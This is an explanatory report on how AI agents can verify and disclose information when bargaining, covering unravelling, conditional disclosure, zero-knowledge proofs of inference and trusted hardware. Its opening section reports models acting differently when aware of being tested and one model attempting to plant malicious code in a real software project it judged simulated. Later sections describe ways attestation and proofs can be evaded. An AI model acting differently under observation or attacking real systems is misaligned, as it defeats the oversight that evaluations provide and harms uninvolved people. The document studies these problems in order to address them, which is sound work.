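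Other evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when models' awareness was reduced and fell when it was increased. Tests would therefore make such models look safer than they are.

An agent that acts the same whether or not it believes it is being tested would be safe to simulate even if it recognised every simulation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Another agent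 would need to know both to judge how far to trust a good result.

### Mistaking reality for a simulation

Models also make the opposite mistake. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

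In the theory of joint simulation, being unsure whether an encounter is real makes an agent behave well, because its simulated actions affect a real outcome it cares about. But an agent that treats simulated harm as harmless may become more dangerous in a real encounter that it mistakes for a simulation. Making simulations harder to distinguish from real encounters would not fix this.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it believes the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since both an honest agent and a dishonest one that recognises the test will pass. More trials won't help if the dishonest agent recognises them all. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model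 so often expressed awareness of being tested.

Testers can at least estimate how easily models recognise a particular test as a test, using a tool from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). A counterpart could use something similar to judge its own simulations before relying on them. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internal workings to counter evaluation awareness, including awareness that a model doesn't express. A bargaining partner would rarely obtain such access, though a government might.

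Simulation is more dependable when the agent that acts is a short program with a few simple inputs, as in the donation example, even if a language model wrote the program.

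## Disclosing private information on agreed conditions

Reading code and running simulations help an agent find out what another agent will do. Bargaining can also fail because of hidden facts, such as how strong a party is or how little it would accept. An agent that can prove such facts must decide which to disclose, and others will draw conclusions from what it withholds.

### Why silence looks weak

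Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that the ability to prove a fact can lead everyone to disclose it. Economists call this unravelling. As Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain in *From Design to Disclosure*, the argument assumes that the informed party cannot say anything false but need not tell the whole truth.

Suppose four sellers have machines worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000. Each can prove its machine's value for free, and buyers pay what they expect a machine to be worth. If nobody disclosed anything, every machine would sell for the average, $2,500. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how this silence breaks down, starting with the seller who has the best news:

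1. The owner of the $4,000 machine proves its value and gets $4,000. The other three machines are worth $2,000 on average.
2. The owner of the $3,000 machine now prefers proving its value to accepting $2,000. The last two machines are worth $1,500 on average.
3. The owner of the $2,000 machine discloses for the same reason.
4. Buyers conclude that the only silent seller has the $1,000 machine, and offer $1,000.

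Unravelling would rescue the used-car market described earlier, because owners of good cars could prove their quality and get a fair price.

### When parties can still stay silent

Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. If proving a machine's value costs $600, the owners of the two best machines still disclose, but the other two stay silent and get $1,500 each. The owner of the $2,000 machine would have only $1,400 left after paying for the proof.

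It also stops if buyers don't know whether a seller has any proof. Suppose proof is free again, but half of all sellers have none, whatever their machine is worth. A silent seller might then have a good machine, so buyers offer silent sellers about $2,167, and a seller who could prove that a machine is worth $2,000 does better to stay silent. If only 10% of sellers lacked proof, silent sellers would get about $1,462, and among sellers with proof, only those with the worst machines would gain from silence. An agent could therefore lose the protection of silence because verification tools had become common.

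People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In a laboratory game, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*).

Some facts are harmful to reveal because the other side can use them. If a buyer proves that it would pay up to $80, a seller who sets the price will charge $80, leaving the buyer with no gain. Ali and colleagues show that many outcomes are then possible, from full disclosure to none. Vague disclosure can help. Suppose buyers' limits are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the good costs the seller nothing. Without disclosure, the seller does best to charge $50. A buyer with a limit of $40 won't pay that, but if it proves only that its limit is below $50, the seller does best to charge $25, and both gain.

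### When the option to disclose does harm

Where unravelling works, voluntary disclosure is effectively compulsory. The owner of the $1,000 machine would have got $2,500 if nobody could prove anything, but can't get that price by refusing to disclose. The same worry arises in health insurance, where people with good genetic test results might disclose them and leave everyone else looking like a bad risk. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests. Ali and colleagues find that letting customers disclose evidence to an insurer could leave them better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium the parties reach.

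In the machine market, sellers as a group lose nothing, because some gain what others lose. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the option to disclose is harmful on average. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a potential attacker doesn't know which. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
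|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If nobody can prove the defender's strength, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. The attacker therefore makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

Now suppose the defender has an AI adviser that can publicly prove how strong the defender is. If the defender is strong, the adviser discloses this, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker treats silence as proof of weakness and responds with a major attack, so a weak defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The attacker gains 1 on average, so the two sides' combined average payoff falls by 4.5.

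The adviser in this example is competent, loyal and truthful. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the defender would do better if the adviser could bind itself to silence before learning the defender's strength. An ordinary promise would not be enough, because an adviser that learns the defender is strong gains by speaking. The example weakens the case for promoting verification, since a tool that confirms only true statements can still reduce total welfare.

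### Disclosing only to a party that is bound

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that discloses a fact only if the recipient is committed to using it in an agreed way. Their main example is a war that ordinary disclosure can't prevent, because the evidence of an army's strength also exposes its weak point.

The following numbers fit their model. Country A offers country B a share of some territory worth 100. If B refuses, they fight for all of it, and each loses 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. B wins 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% of the time if it is weak, so fighting is worth 60 to a strong B and 20 to a weak one. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is strong. A could offer 60, which B would always accept, and keep 40. Offering 20 gives A 80 if B is weak and a war worth 20 to A if B is strong,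 which averages 44. A therefore offers 20, and a strong B goes to war.

A strong B could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. With a sneak attack on the right place, A would gain 5 and B would lose 15, while A would lose 10 if it attacked the wrong place. A would attack after an inspection but not on a guess. B would then get A's improved offer of 60 but lose 15 in the attack, leaving it with 45. War is worth 60 to B, so B keeps the inspectors out.

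Under conditional disclosure, B admits the inspectors only if A is committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering a share equal to B's chance of winning.

| | A, on average | B, if strong | B, if weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 44 | 60 | 20 |
| A strong B discloses and A is not bound | 59 | 45 | 20 |
| B discloses and A is bound | 46 | 70 | 30 |

Both countries do better with conditional disclosure than with no disclosure, whether B is strong or weak. A would most like B to disclose without conditions, but B won't.

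B might not need the condition if it could prove its strength without exposing the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton's earlier workshop version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), shows that ordinary unravelling would then prevent the war. But it also describes a contest in which the private fact has no separate part to hide. Two firms compete for a prize, and both pay their bids, as companies do when they lobby for the same contract. Each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation, and each bids half the square of that valuation. If the valuations are 0.8 and 0.6, the firms spend 0.32 and 0.18, and only the first wins the prize.

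With conditional disclosure, they could agree that the firm with the higher valuation will make a tiny bid and the other will bid nothing. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 then expects nearly 0.64 instead of 0.32. The agreement depends on proof, because the firm with the lower valuation would otherwise exaggerate. (Whoever receives the firms' bids, of course, might call this collusion.)

### What conditional disclosure can achieve

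In the formal model, each player learns its private facts and then submits a device containing two rules. One rule determines which other players to disclose those facts to, and the other determines the player's action. Both rules depend on the devices the other players submit, which keeps players from each waiting for the other to disclose first. CliqueBot avoids a similar circularity by comparing programs' texts.

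If all the players submit the agreed devices, they disclose everything to one another and carry out an agreed plan, which can depend on what they disclose. If one player submits a different device, the others still disclose everything among themselves, but they tell that player nothing and punish it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games. The possible equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and "interim individually rational". Payoffs are interim individually rational if each player, knowing its own private information but not the others', expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. The others may not know that player's private information, so the same punishment must work whatever that information is. The punishment may also fail if the player learns the others' private information, so they withhold it.

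Efficient outcomes that meet these conditions are therefore possible, including those that would fail if players could lie. Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that can't verify private facts. Her theorem covers only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying, which excludes the agreement between A and B, because a weak B would claim to be strong and get 70 instead of 30. This restriction is serious, because Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that in some standard settings where a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation, no arrangement can both make honesty worthwhile and secure every beneficial trade.

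Conditional disclosure could also help the weak defender. Suppose the attacker commits to staying away if the defender is strong and making only a minor attack if it is weak. The defender discloses on that condition and gets 2.5 on average, and the attacker gets 2. Both do better than if nobody could prove anything. But the attacker has little reason to commit if it expects a strong defender to disclose anyway, because it can then identify weak defenders without committing and average 2.5. The defender's device must therefore withhold the information from an attacker that hasn't committed, even when disclosing would help a strong defender at that moment.

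### Programs that disclose to each other

The devices in the theorem recognise only particular devices, so they are as brittle as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program whose response depends on what other programs do. It extends Oesterheld's method, in which a program occasionally cooperates without a simulation and otherwise simulates the other player.

Their program simulates what the other programs disclose and how they act. It carries out the agreed plan if the others disclose and carry out their parts, and otherwise punishes them. It discloses to a program that also discloses and either follows the plan or joins in punishing any program that doesn't. With a small probability ε, it discloses or cooperates unconditionally, which ends the chain of simulations. The programs share random numbers so that they all do this together, but they have no access to their depth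 in the chain, so they can't distinguish a simulation from the real encounter.

The unconditional steps make the program slightly exploitable. If the highest payoff in the game is 100 and ε is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2 on average by submitting a different program. The victim could lose much more than that player gains, because the program may occasionally disclose a secret to a player it is about to punish. Even a 1% chance of exposure might be too high for a country with a fatal weak point.

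### Proving the facts without giving away the rest

The theorem assumes that each player can prove its private facts. Others can inspect an army or a bank balance, but the lowest price a company would accept exists mainly in its managers' plans. An agent could reveal the limit written in its instructions, but its owner might have written a false one to get a better deal.

Sharing source code creates the opposite problem, because a counterpart that reads an agent's code to check its commitments may also find the agent's private information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing code may be impractical for this kind of scheme. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy and private information in separate modules, so others can read only the strategy. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies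 would read each other's full code and report only the agreed actions and disclosures. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

Both approaches are harder with neural networks, whose commitments may be implicit in their weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. They accept that no current AI system or human institution is as transparent, or as able to commit, as their theory requires.

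### Making a recipient forget

The agreement between A and B also fails if, after the deal, A can still use what it has learned. People can't promise to forget, but Hammond and colleagues note that an AI system could become more trustworthy by credibly committing to erase the private information it receives.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that erases chosen memories. With it, two generals could inspect each other's bases, negotiate a settlement and then forget what they had seen, so neither could use it in a surprise attack. AI agents could instead use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps a program's data hidden even from the computer's owner. Schlegel and Sun observe that the standard unravelling results assume that nobody can take a disclosure back, so deletion might change who chooses to disclose.

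*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to inventors, who must describe an invention to sell it, though the buyer may then use it without paying. In the proposed scheme, the inventor's agent reveals the invention to the investor's agent inside the protected hardware. If the agents agree on a price, the investor pays the inventor and receives the invention. Otherwise the hardware deletes everything. Suppose an invention is worth $100,000 with investment and $40,000 without it. An inventor who fears theft discloses nothing and gets $40,000. Under the scheme, the two sides split the extra $60,000 equally, so the inventor gets $70,000 and the investor $30,000.

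The protection has a limit, because if a secret is valuable enough, it is worthwhile for the hardware's operators to steal it and risk a penalty. Stephenson and colleagues calculate the maximum value that is safe and suggest that inventors with more valuable ideas disclose only part of them. They also find that when agents make mistakes, capping the buyer's budget and setting a minimum price for the seller preserves most of the gains.

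### Whether AI agents use the protection

Agents must also recognise when disclosure is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to answer an investor's questions about an invention. They varied what the models knew about the security of the conversation, and another model scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. In two of the four set-ups, the models could request an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program it is running. (The hardware and the attestations were simulated.)

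| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The conversation is not protected | 0.303 |
| It is protected, according to the instructions | 0.445 |
| The instructions say so and the attestation passes | 0.468 |
| The instructions say so but the attestation fails | 0.091 |

A failed attestation made all ten models more guarded. But on average, a successful one did little to increase disclosure beyond its level with the bare claim in the instructions. Seven models disclosed more after it and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. The models' willingness to act on an unsupported claim is also a weakness, since a dishonest counterpart could make the same claim.

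Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried protected negotiations between models in the board game Diplomacy. They expected more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones. Newer models might do better, but these results suggest that secure hardware alone won't lead agents to share what they know.

### Agreeing on what to do with the facts

Even if B proves that it is strong, the two countries must still agree on a split. War would give B 60 and A 20, so any share for B between 60 and 80 is at least as good for both as war. If A's device accepts only a plan that gives B 62, and B's accepts only one that gives it 78, neither device will recognise the other as cooperative. B then won't disclose its strength, and the countries may fight even though their devices could have prevented it.

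DiGiovanni and Clifton say that developers may need to coordinate on an outcome in advance or make their devices flexible about which outcomes they accept. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites later work that treats deciding what to reveal as a bargaining problem. Agents could then negotiate the terms of disclosure before revealing anything, but each would still push for terms that favoured it.

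## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about AI models

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country B wanted to prove that its army was strong without showing where it was weak. An AI agent has the same problem with its program. Its counterpart may need to know only that a certain model wrote an offer, or that a deal is possible at some price, and the agent's owner has good reasons to keep everything else private. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed tools that can prove one such fact without revealing the rest. The tools differ in what they prove, what they cost and whom the parties still have to trust.

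### Fixing a choice without revealing it

The simplest tool uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. Anyone can compute a file's hash quickly, but there is no known practical way to find two files with the same hash.

Two agents could use this to run the joint lottery that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which each player submits a number between 0 and 1 and the fractional part of the sum decides who gives way. If the numbers arrive one after the other, whoever sends second can pick a number that wins. Row and Column can prevent this as follows:

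1. Row picks 0.37 and a long random string, and sends Column the hash of the two together.
2. Column picks 0.85 and sends it openly.
3. Row reveals 0.37 and the random string. Column hashes them and checks that the result matches what Row sent first.
4. The numbers add up to 1.22, so the result is 0.22. If the agents have agreed that Row gives way below 0.5, Row gives way.

Cryptographers call the hash a commitment. Their sense of the word is narrower than game theorists', because the hash fixes a piece of information and not a future action. It is binding, because Row could change its choice only by finding a second number and string with the same hash. It is also hiding, because Column can't work out the number from the hash. Without the random string, Column could hash every number from 0.00 to 0.99 and see which one matched. Row can still refuse to carry out step 3 when it sees that it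 has lost, so the rules should treat silence as a loss.

A developer can commit to a model by publishing a hash of its weights. Cryptographers often build such a commitment as a tree. They split the weights into pieces, hash each piece, and hash the hashes in pairs until one is left. The developer can later reveal one piece, along with the hashes that connect it to the final hash, and keep the other pieces secret. If there are a million pieces, about 20 connecting hashes are needed. The published hash lets others check that the weights have stayed the same, but it doesn't show how the model behaves or whether the developer is using it.

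### Proving a statement without showing the evidence

A developer could prove that the committed weights produced an answer by revealing the weights, but that would give the model away. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out what such a proof must achieve:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover with a true statement can convince an honest checker.
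- **Soundness:** a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.
- **Zero knowledge:** the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

A short exchange devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr satisfies all of these at once. Suppose Row has to prove that it is authorised to act for a company. The company has published the number 13 and given Row a secret number, 7. The numbers are linked because 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Row wants to show that it knows the secret without revealing it. From here on, each power or product stands for its remainder after division by 23.

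1. Row picks another number at random, say 4, and sends 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.
2. Column replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. Row multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so Row subtracts 22 and sends 3.
4. Column checks that 2<sup>3</sup> equals 16 × 13<sup>3</sup>. Both are 8, so Column accepts.

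The check works because 2<sup>4 + 3 × 7</sup> equals 2<sup>4</sup> × (2<sup>7</sup>)<sup>3</sup>. An impostor who guesses the challenge in advance can prepare for it, but can't prepare for two. Anyone who can answer two different challenges after sending the same first message can calculate the secret from the answers. Real systems use numbers so large that it is practically impossible to guess the challenge or work out the secret from the published number.

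Column learns nothing about the secret, because it could have written the whole exchange itself by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then calculating a first message that fits. Column is convinced only because it knows that Row sent 16 before seeing the challenge.

### How a model's answer becomes a provable statement

For a language model, the proof must show that the committed weights produce a given reply to a given prompt. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves this.

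The statement to be proved must first be definitely true or false. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and their results can vary with the software and the order in which a chip adds numbers. One different token (a word or part of a word) can change everything that follows. Solberg therefore converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers and has an exact rule for every rounding.

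The next step is to write the calculation as equations. Additions and multiplications are already equations. For more complicated functions, such as exponentials, the system uses a public table that lists the right output for each input, and the prover shows that each of its input-output pairs appears in the table. The prover then commits to all the values computed between the prompt and the reply.

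Checking billions of equations one at a time would take too long, so the proof system encodes each list of values as a polynomial and tests it at a random point. The list (3, 5), for example, becomes the line 3 + 2*x*, which equals 3 when *x* is 0 and 5 when *x* is 1. If a cheating prover changes the list to (3, 6), the line becomes 3 + 3*x*. The two lines agree only at *x* = 0, so a test at an *x* chosen at random from billions of possibilities will almost certainly expose the change. Longer lists need polynomials with more variables, but a single wrong value still changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. Sable's prover gets its random points by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can't choose convenient ones and nobody has to be online to challenge it. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2<sup>−103</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>31</sup>.

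Sable works with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion. This makes the proof faster, but two different totals could look the same if one of them exceeded the prime. A prover could use this to alter the calculation and still pass verification, so the system also proves that the numbers stay within range.

A dishonest server could cheat without changing the model. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the server could run the same prompt many times and send only the reply it liked best. In Sable, the random choices depend on a number that the client supplies. The proof also covers the rule for when to stop, so the server can't cut a reply short.

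### What proofs of inference cost

According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM (2024) was the first system able to prove inference (running a trained model to get an answer) for a model with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a model of that size and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, a single run of the model's calculation. At one pass per token, proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. A general-purpose compiler from 2025 needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and zkPyTorch needed 150 seconds per token for one with 8 billion.

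Two systems released by November 2026 are much faster. One is Sable, and the other is FlashProve, from Anthropic.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest model** | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| **Proving speed** | 803 seconds per forward pass | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 111 tokens per second |
| **Size of proof** | 0.18 MB (for a 7-billion model) | 141 MB | 19 MB |
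| **Hides the weights** | Yes | No | Yes |

Sable can prove a whole reply at once because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text together. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

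Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users currently can't tell whether a routing service has secretly replaced the model they asked for with a cheaper one. FlashProve is meant to address this by having the provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference (*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

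FlashProve's proofs cover less than Sable's. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a 1,024-token passage. At 111 tokens per second, that takes about nine seconds of computing. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random choices or detect when the server has cut a reply short. Each commitment can hide the weights for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up design, avoids this limit by using fresh randomness to hide the weights in every proof. It also reads only the parts of the model that a prompt uses.

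A client also needs to know which model the proof covers. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B that Sable proves picks the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. These differences seem small enough for most uses, but a proof about the converted model does not formally establish anything about the original, including any safety tests that the original passed.

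Some methods need less computation but give a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds, while the lighter method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculation and a fraction of a millisecond to open each part of it. But the lighter proof contains the values and weights along a path through the network, so it exposes some of the model, and a single check can miss a change elsewhere. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work.

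*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, described systems for proving inference as early-stage infrastructure that couldn't yet replace ordinary high-volume serving. The newer results don't change that, since few companies would pay 70 times as much for every message. But agents don't need to prove every message. In a negotiation worth thousands of dollars, they could afford to prove the few that contain a final offer or a promise.

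### Proving how a developer trained or tested a model

A counterpart might also want proof of how a developer trained a model, for example that the training data contained no instructions to deceive customers. This takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover every training step. Among the earlier systems that Liang and colleagues compare, Kaizen took 882 seconds per step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, so 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Another took 100 hours to prove that the training of a model with only 41,000 parameters had followed a privacy rule.

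Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how the finished model performs on a test. The auditor first chooses what to measure, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test questions only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then runs the test and proves the score without revealing the weights. The score might measure how well the model predicts medical text, how differently it treats two groups, or how likely it is to give a suitable refusal to a harmful request.

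Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on a test of 512 tokens. Verification takes less than half a second. The developer also has to commit to each model once, which takes about half an hour for the largest. They measured the main operations separately, on made-up numbers, and added up the results instead of timing complete proofs.

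A proved score covers only the questions tested, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a broader guarantee of safety. Committing first stops the developer from preparing the model for the exact questions, but the model could still detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

### Hiding the rules of a deal

The same cryptography can hide the terms an agent offers. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) describes how Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for a poem. He gave a lawyer a sealed minimum price and asked the publisher to make an offer. Any offer at or above the minimum would buy the poem at the minimum price, so the publisher had no reason to bid low. But the lawyer told the publisher the minimum, and the publisher could then bid exactly that.

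Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with a protocol. The seller commits to a price, and the buyer then states the most it would pay. If the price is within that limit, the seller reveals it and they trade. Otherwise, the seller gives a zero-knowledge proof that the price was higher, and the buyer learns nothing else about it.

The commitment uses the same arithmetic as Schnorr's exchange. The seller writes the price in binary and hides each digit separately, sending a random power of 2 for a 0 and a random power of 3 for a 1. If it sends 9, the buyer can't tell which digit it stands for, because 2<sup>5</sup> and 3<sup>2</sup> both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. To change the digit later, the seller would need to know both exponents. Finding both is easy with numbers this small but infeasible with large ones. The calculations are light enough for a smartwatch, according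 to Canetti and colleagues.

They prove that the approach works for any set of rules, not just a price. An employer could offer an agent a fixed share of net revenue and prove that the expected pay would cover the agent's costs, without ever disclosing the share. They suggest using this to hire several agents without letting them compare terms. The secrecy benefits the party that writes the rules, and the other party has to know which properties to ask about. For example, an agent that asks only whether its pay covers its costs won't learn that another agent gets twice as much.

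The buyer in the price example also has less privacy than the seller, because it has to state its limit even when no sale follows.

### Learning only whether a deal exists

Secure computation can protect both sides. It lets parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 and a buyer will pay up to $80, and each wants to know whether a deal is possible before revealing anything. If both limits are multiples of $10 up to $100, they can find out like this:

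1. The seller writes ten answers, one for each limit the buyer might have. The answers for $10 to $50 are "no deal", and those for $60 to $100 are "deal".
2. The buyer sends ten digital padlocks that all look alike. It has a key to only the eighth, which matches its limit of $80.
3. The seller locks each answer with the corresponding padlock and returns all ten.
4. The buyer opens the eighth answer, reads "deal" and tells the seller.

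The seller doesn't know which answer the buyer opened, and the buyer can't read the others. A real protocol also has to ensure that the buyer holds only one key and reports the answer truthfully. More general methods can handle any calculation and any number of parties.

The result itself may reveal a secret. If the agents program the calculation to split the difference, it returns a price of $70, and the buyer can work out that the seller's limit was $60. A buyer who could run the test four times with different false limits could also identify the seller's minimum among the ten possibilities. Secure computation keeps inputs private but doesn't ensure that they are true. A seller who enters $75 instead of $60 gets $77.50 under the split-the-difference rule. Secure computation therefore doesn't remove the incentive Fearon described to misrepresent private information, but it makes it safer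 for cautious parties to find out whether talking is worthwhile.

Secure computation is already used in practice. Canetti and colleagues cite a Danish auction of allowances for growing sugar beet that kept the bids private. Running a whole language model this way is much harder, partly because the parties have to exchange so much data during the calculation, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes. Two AI agents would do better to each choose a limit privately and use secure computation only to compare the two numbers.

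### Trusted hardware

The parties can avoid most of these costs if they are willing to trust a chip. A trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor described earlier, runs a program in the ordinary way instead of proving each step. It then produces an attestation to show which program it is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes the means to check its signatures.
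2. The chip hashes the program as it loads.
3. The counterpart sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hash. The number shows that the attestation isn't an old one.
4. The counterpart checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expected.

The hash is useful only if the counterpart has read the program or trusts someone who has. The program that matters can be very short, which makes it easier to check. Stephenson and colleagues designed a scheme for selling inventions, and Bottazzi and Park reduce the program around its two AI agents to a few lines. This outer program controls what gets out, so a reader can see that the invention can't be disclosed without a deal, even without understanding the agents' neural networks. Stephenson and colleagues see the hardware as a replacement for a non-disclosure agreement, which an inventor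 might struggle to enforce in court.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety tests. A developer loads a model into the hardware, an auditor loads the test, and the hardware signs the result. The auditor doesn't see the model, and the developer doesn't see confidential test data. This serves the same purpose as Liang and colleagues' proofs with far less computation, but it requires trusting the companies that make the hardware.

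### The gap between the code shown and the code running

A program game assumes that the program each player reads is the one its counterpart runs. In practice, an agent could show its counterpart one program and run another. Attestation and proofs of inference make this harder, since both link a particular program to a particular run.

These proofs are evidence about a past run, but a counterpart usually wants to know what the agent will do next. A proof that a model wrote a promise doesn't show that the model will keep it. If the program is a short script that can only pay when the goods arrive, the counterpart can read the script and predict the payment. If it is a neural network, the proof establishes which weights ran, but they are as opaque as before. The owner may also replace the model later. A counterpart can require a new proof for every later action, which would expose the replacement,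 but perhaps only after the harm is done.

A party may also run a second system that it hasn't disclosed. A company could correctly prove that its negotiating agent deletes whatever it learns about a supplier's costs, while another of its agents gathers the same facts elsewhere and uses them against the supplier. A proof about one system can't establish that there are no others. The parties can sometimes get round this by giving the verified program sole control of whatever they need to protect. If only that program holds the key to a bank account, a hidden agent can't spend the money. But this doesn't prevent attacks or leaks, which a hidden agent could carry out without a key.

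In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection of several widely used trusted hardware chips by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Some of the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations. An owner with such a key could produce a valid attestation for a program that never ran in protected hardware. *Attestable Audits* also cites an earlier attack, BadRAM, which makes two memory addresses that the processor treats as separate refer to the same physical location.

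noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the stated protection of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion is serious for agents that don't trust each other, because the party with the most to gain from a false attestation often owns the machine. The agents could use a data centre that neither controls, but they would then have to trust its operator. Zero-knowledge proofs don't have this weakness, which is a reason to accept their overhead when the stakes are high.

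### Building a successor together

In *trade or merge?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) suggested a way for two AIs to cooperate even if neither can prove what code it is running. They could jointly build a third AI, check it during construction, and transfer their information and assets to it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs, since both AIs would see every part go in.

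In Dai's proposal, the new AI pursues a weighted average of the two original AIs' goals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, a successor that gave Row and Column equal weight would choose mutual cooperation, because the average payoff is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If Row's goals had more than three quarters of the weight, the successor would have Row defect and Column cooperate, leaving Column with −1. Column would never agree to build that successor, because it can get at least 0 by itself. Joint construction can therefore enforce a bargain, but it doesn't help the parties agree on the weights.

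Either AI might also keep its assets after the successor is ready. To guard against this, they can program the successor so that if only Row hands over its assets, the successor acts just as Row would have acted alone, and likewise for Column. Neither AI then loses by going first, as long as little is lost in the handover itself.

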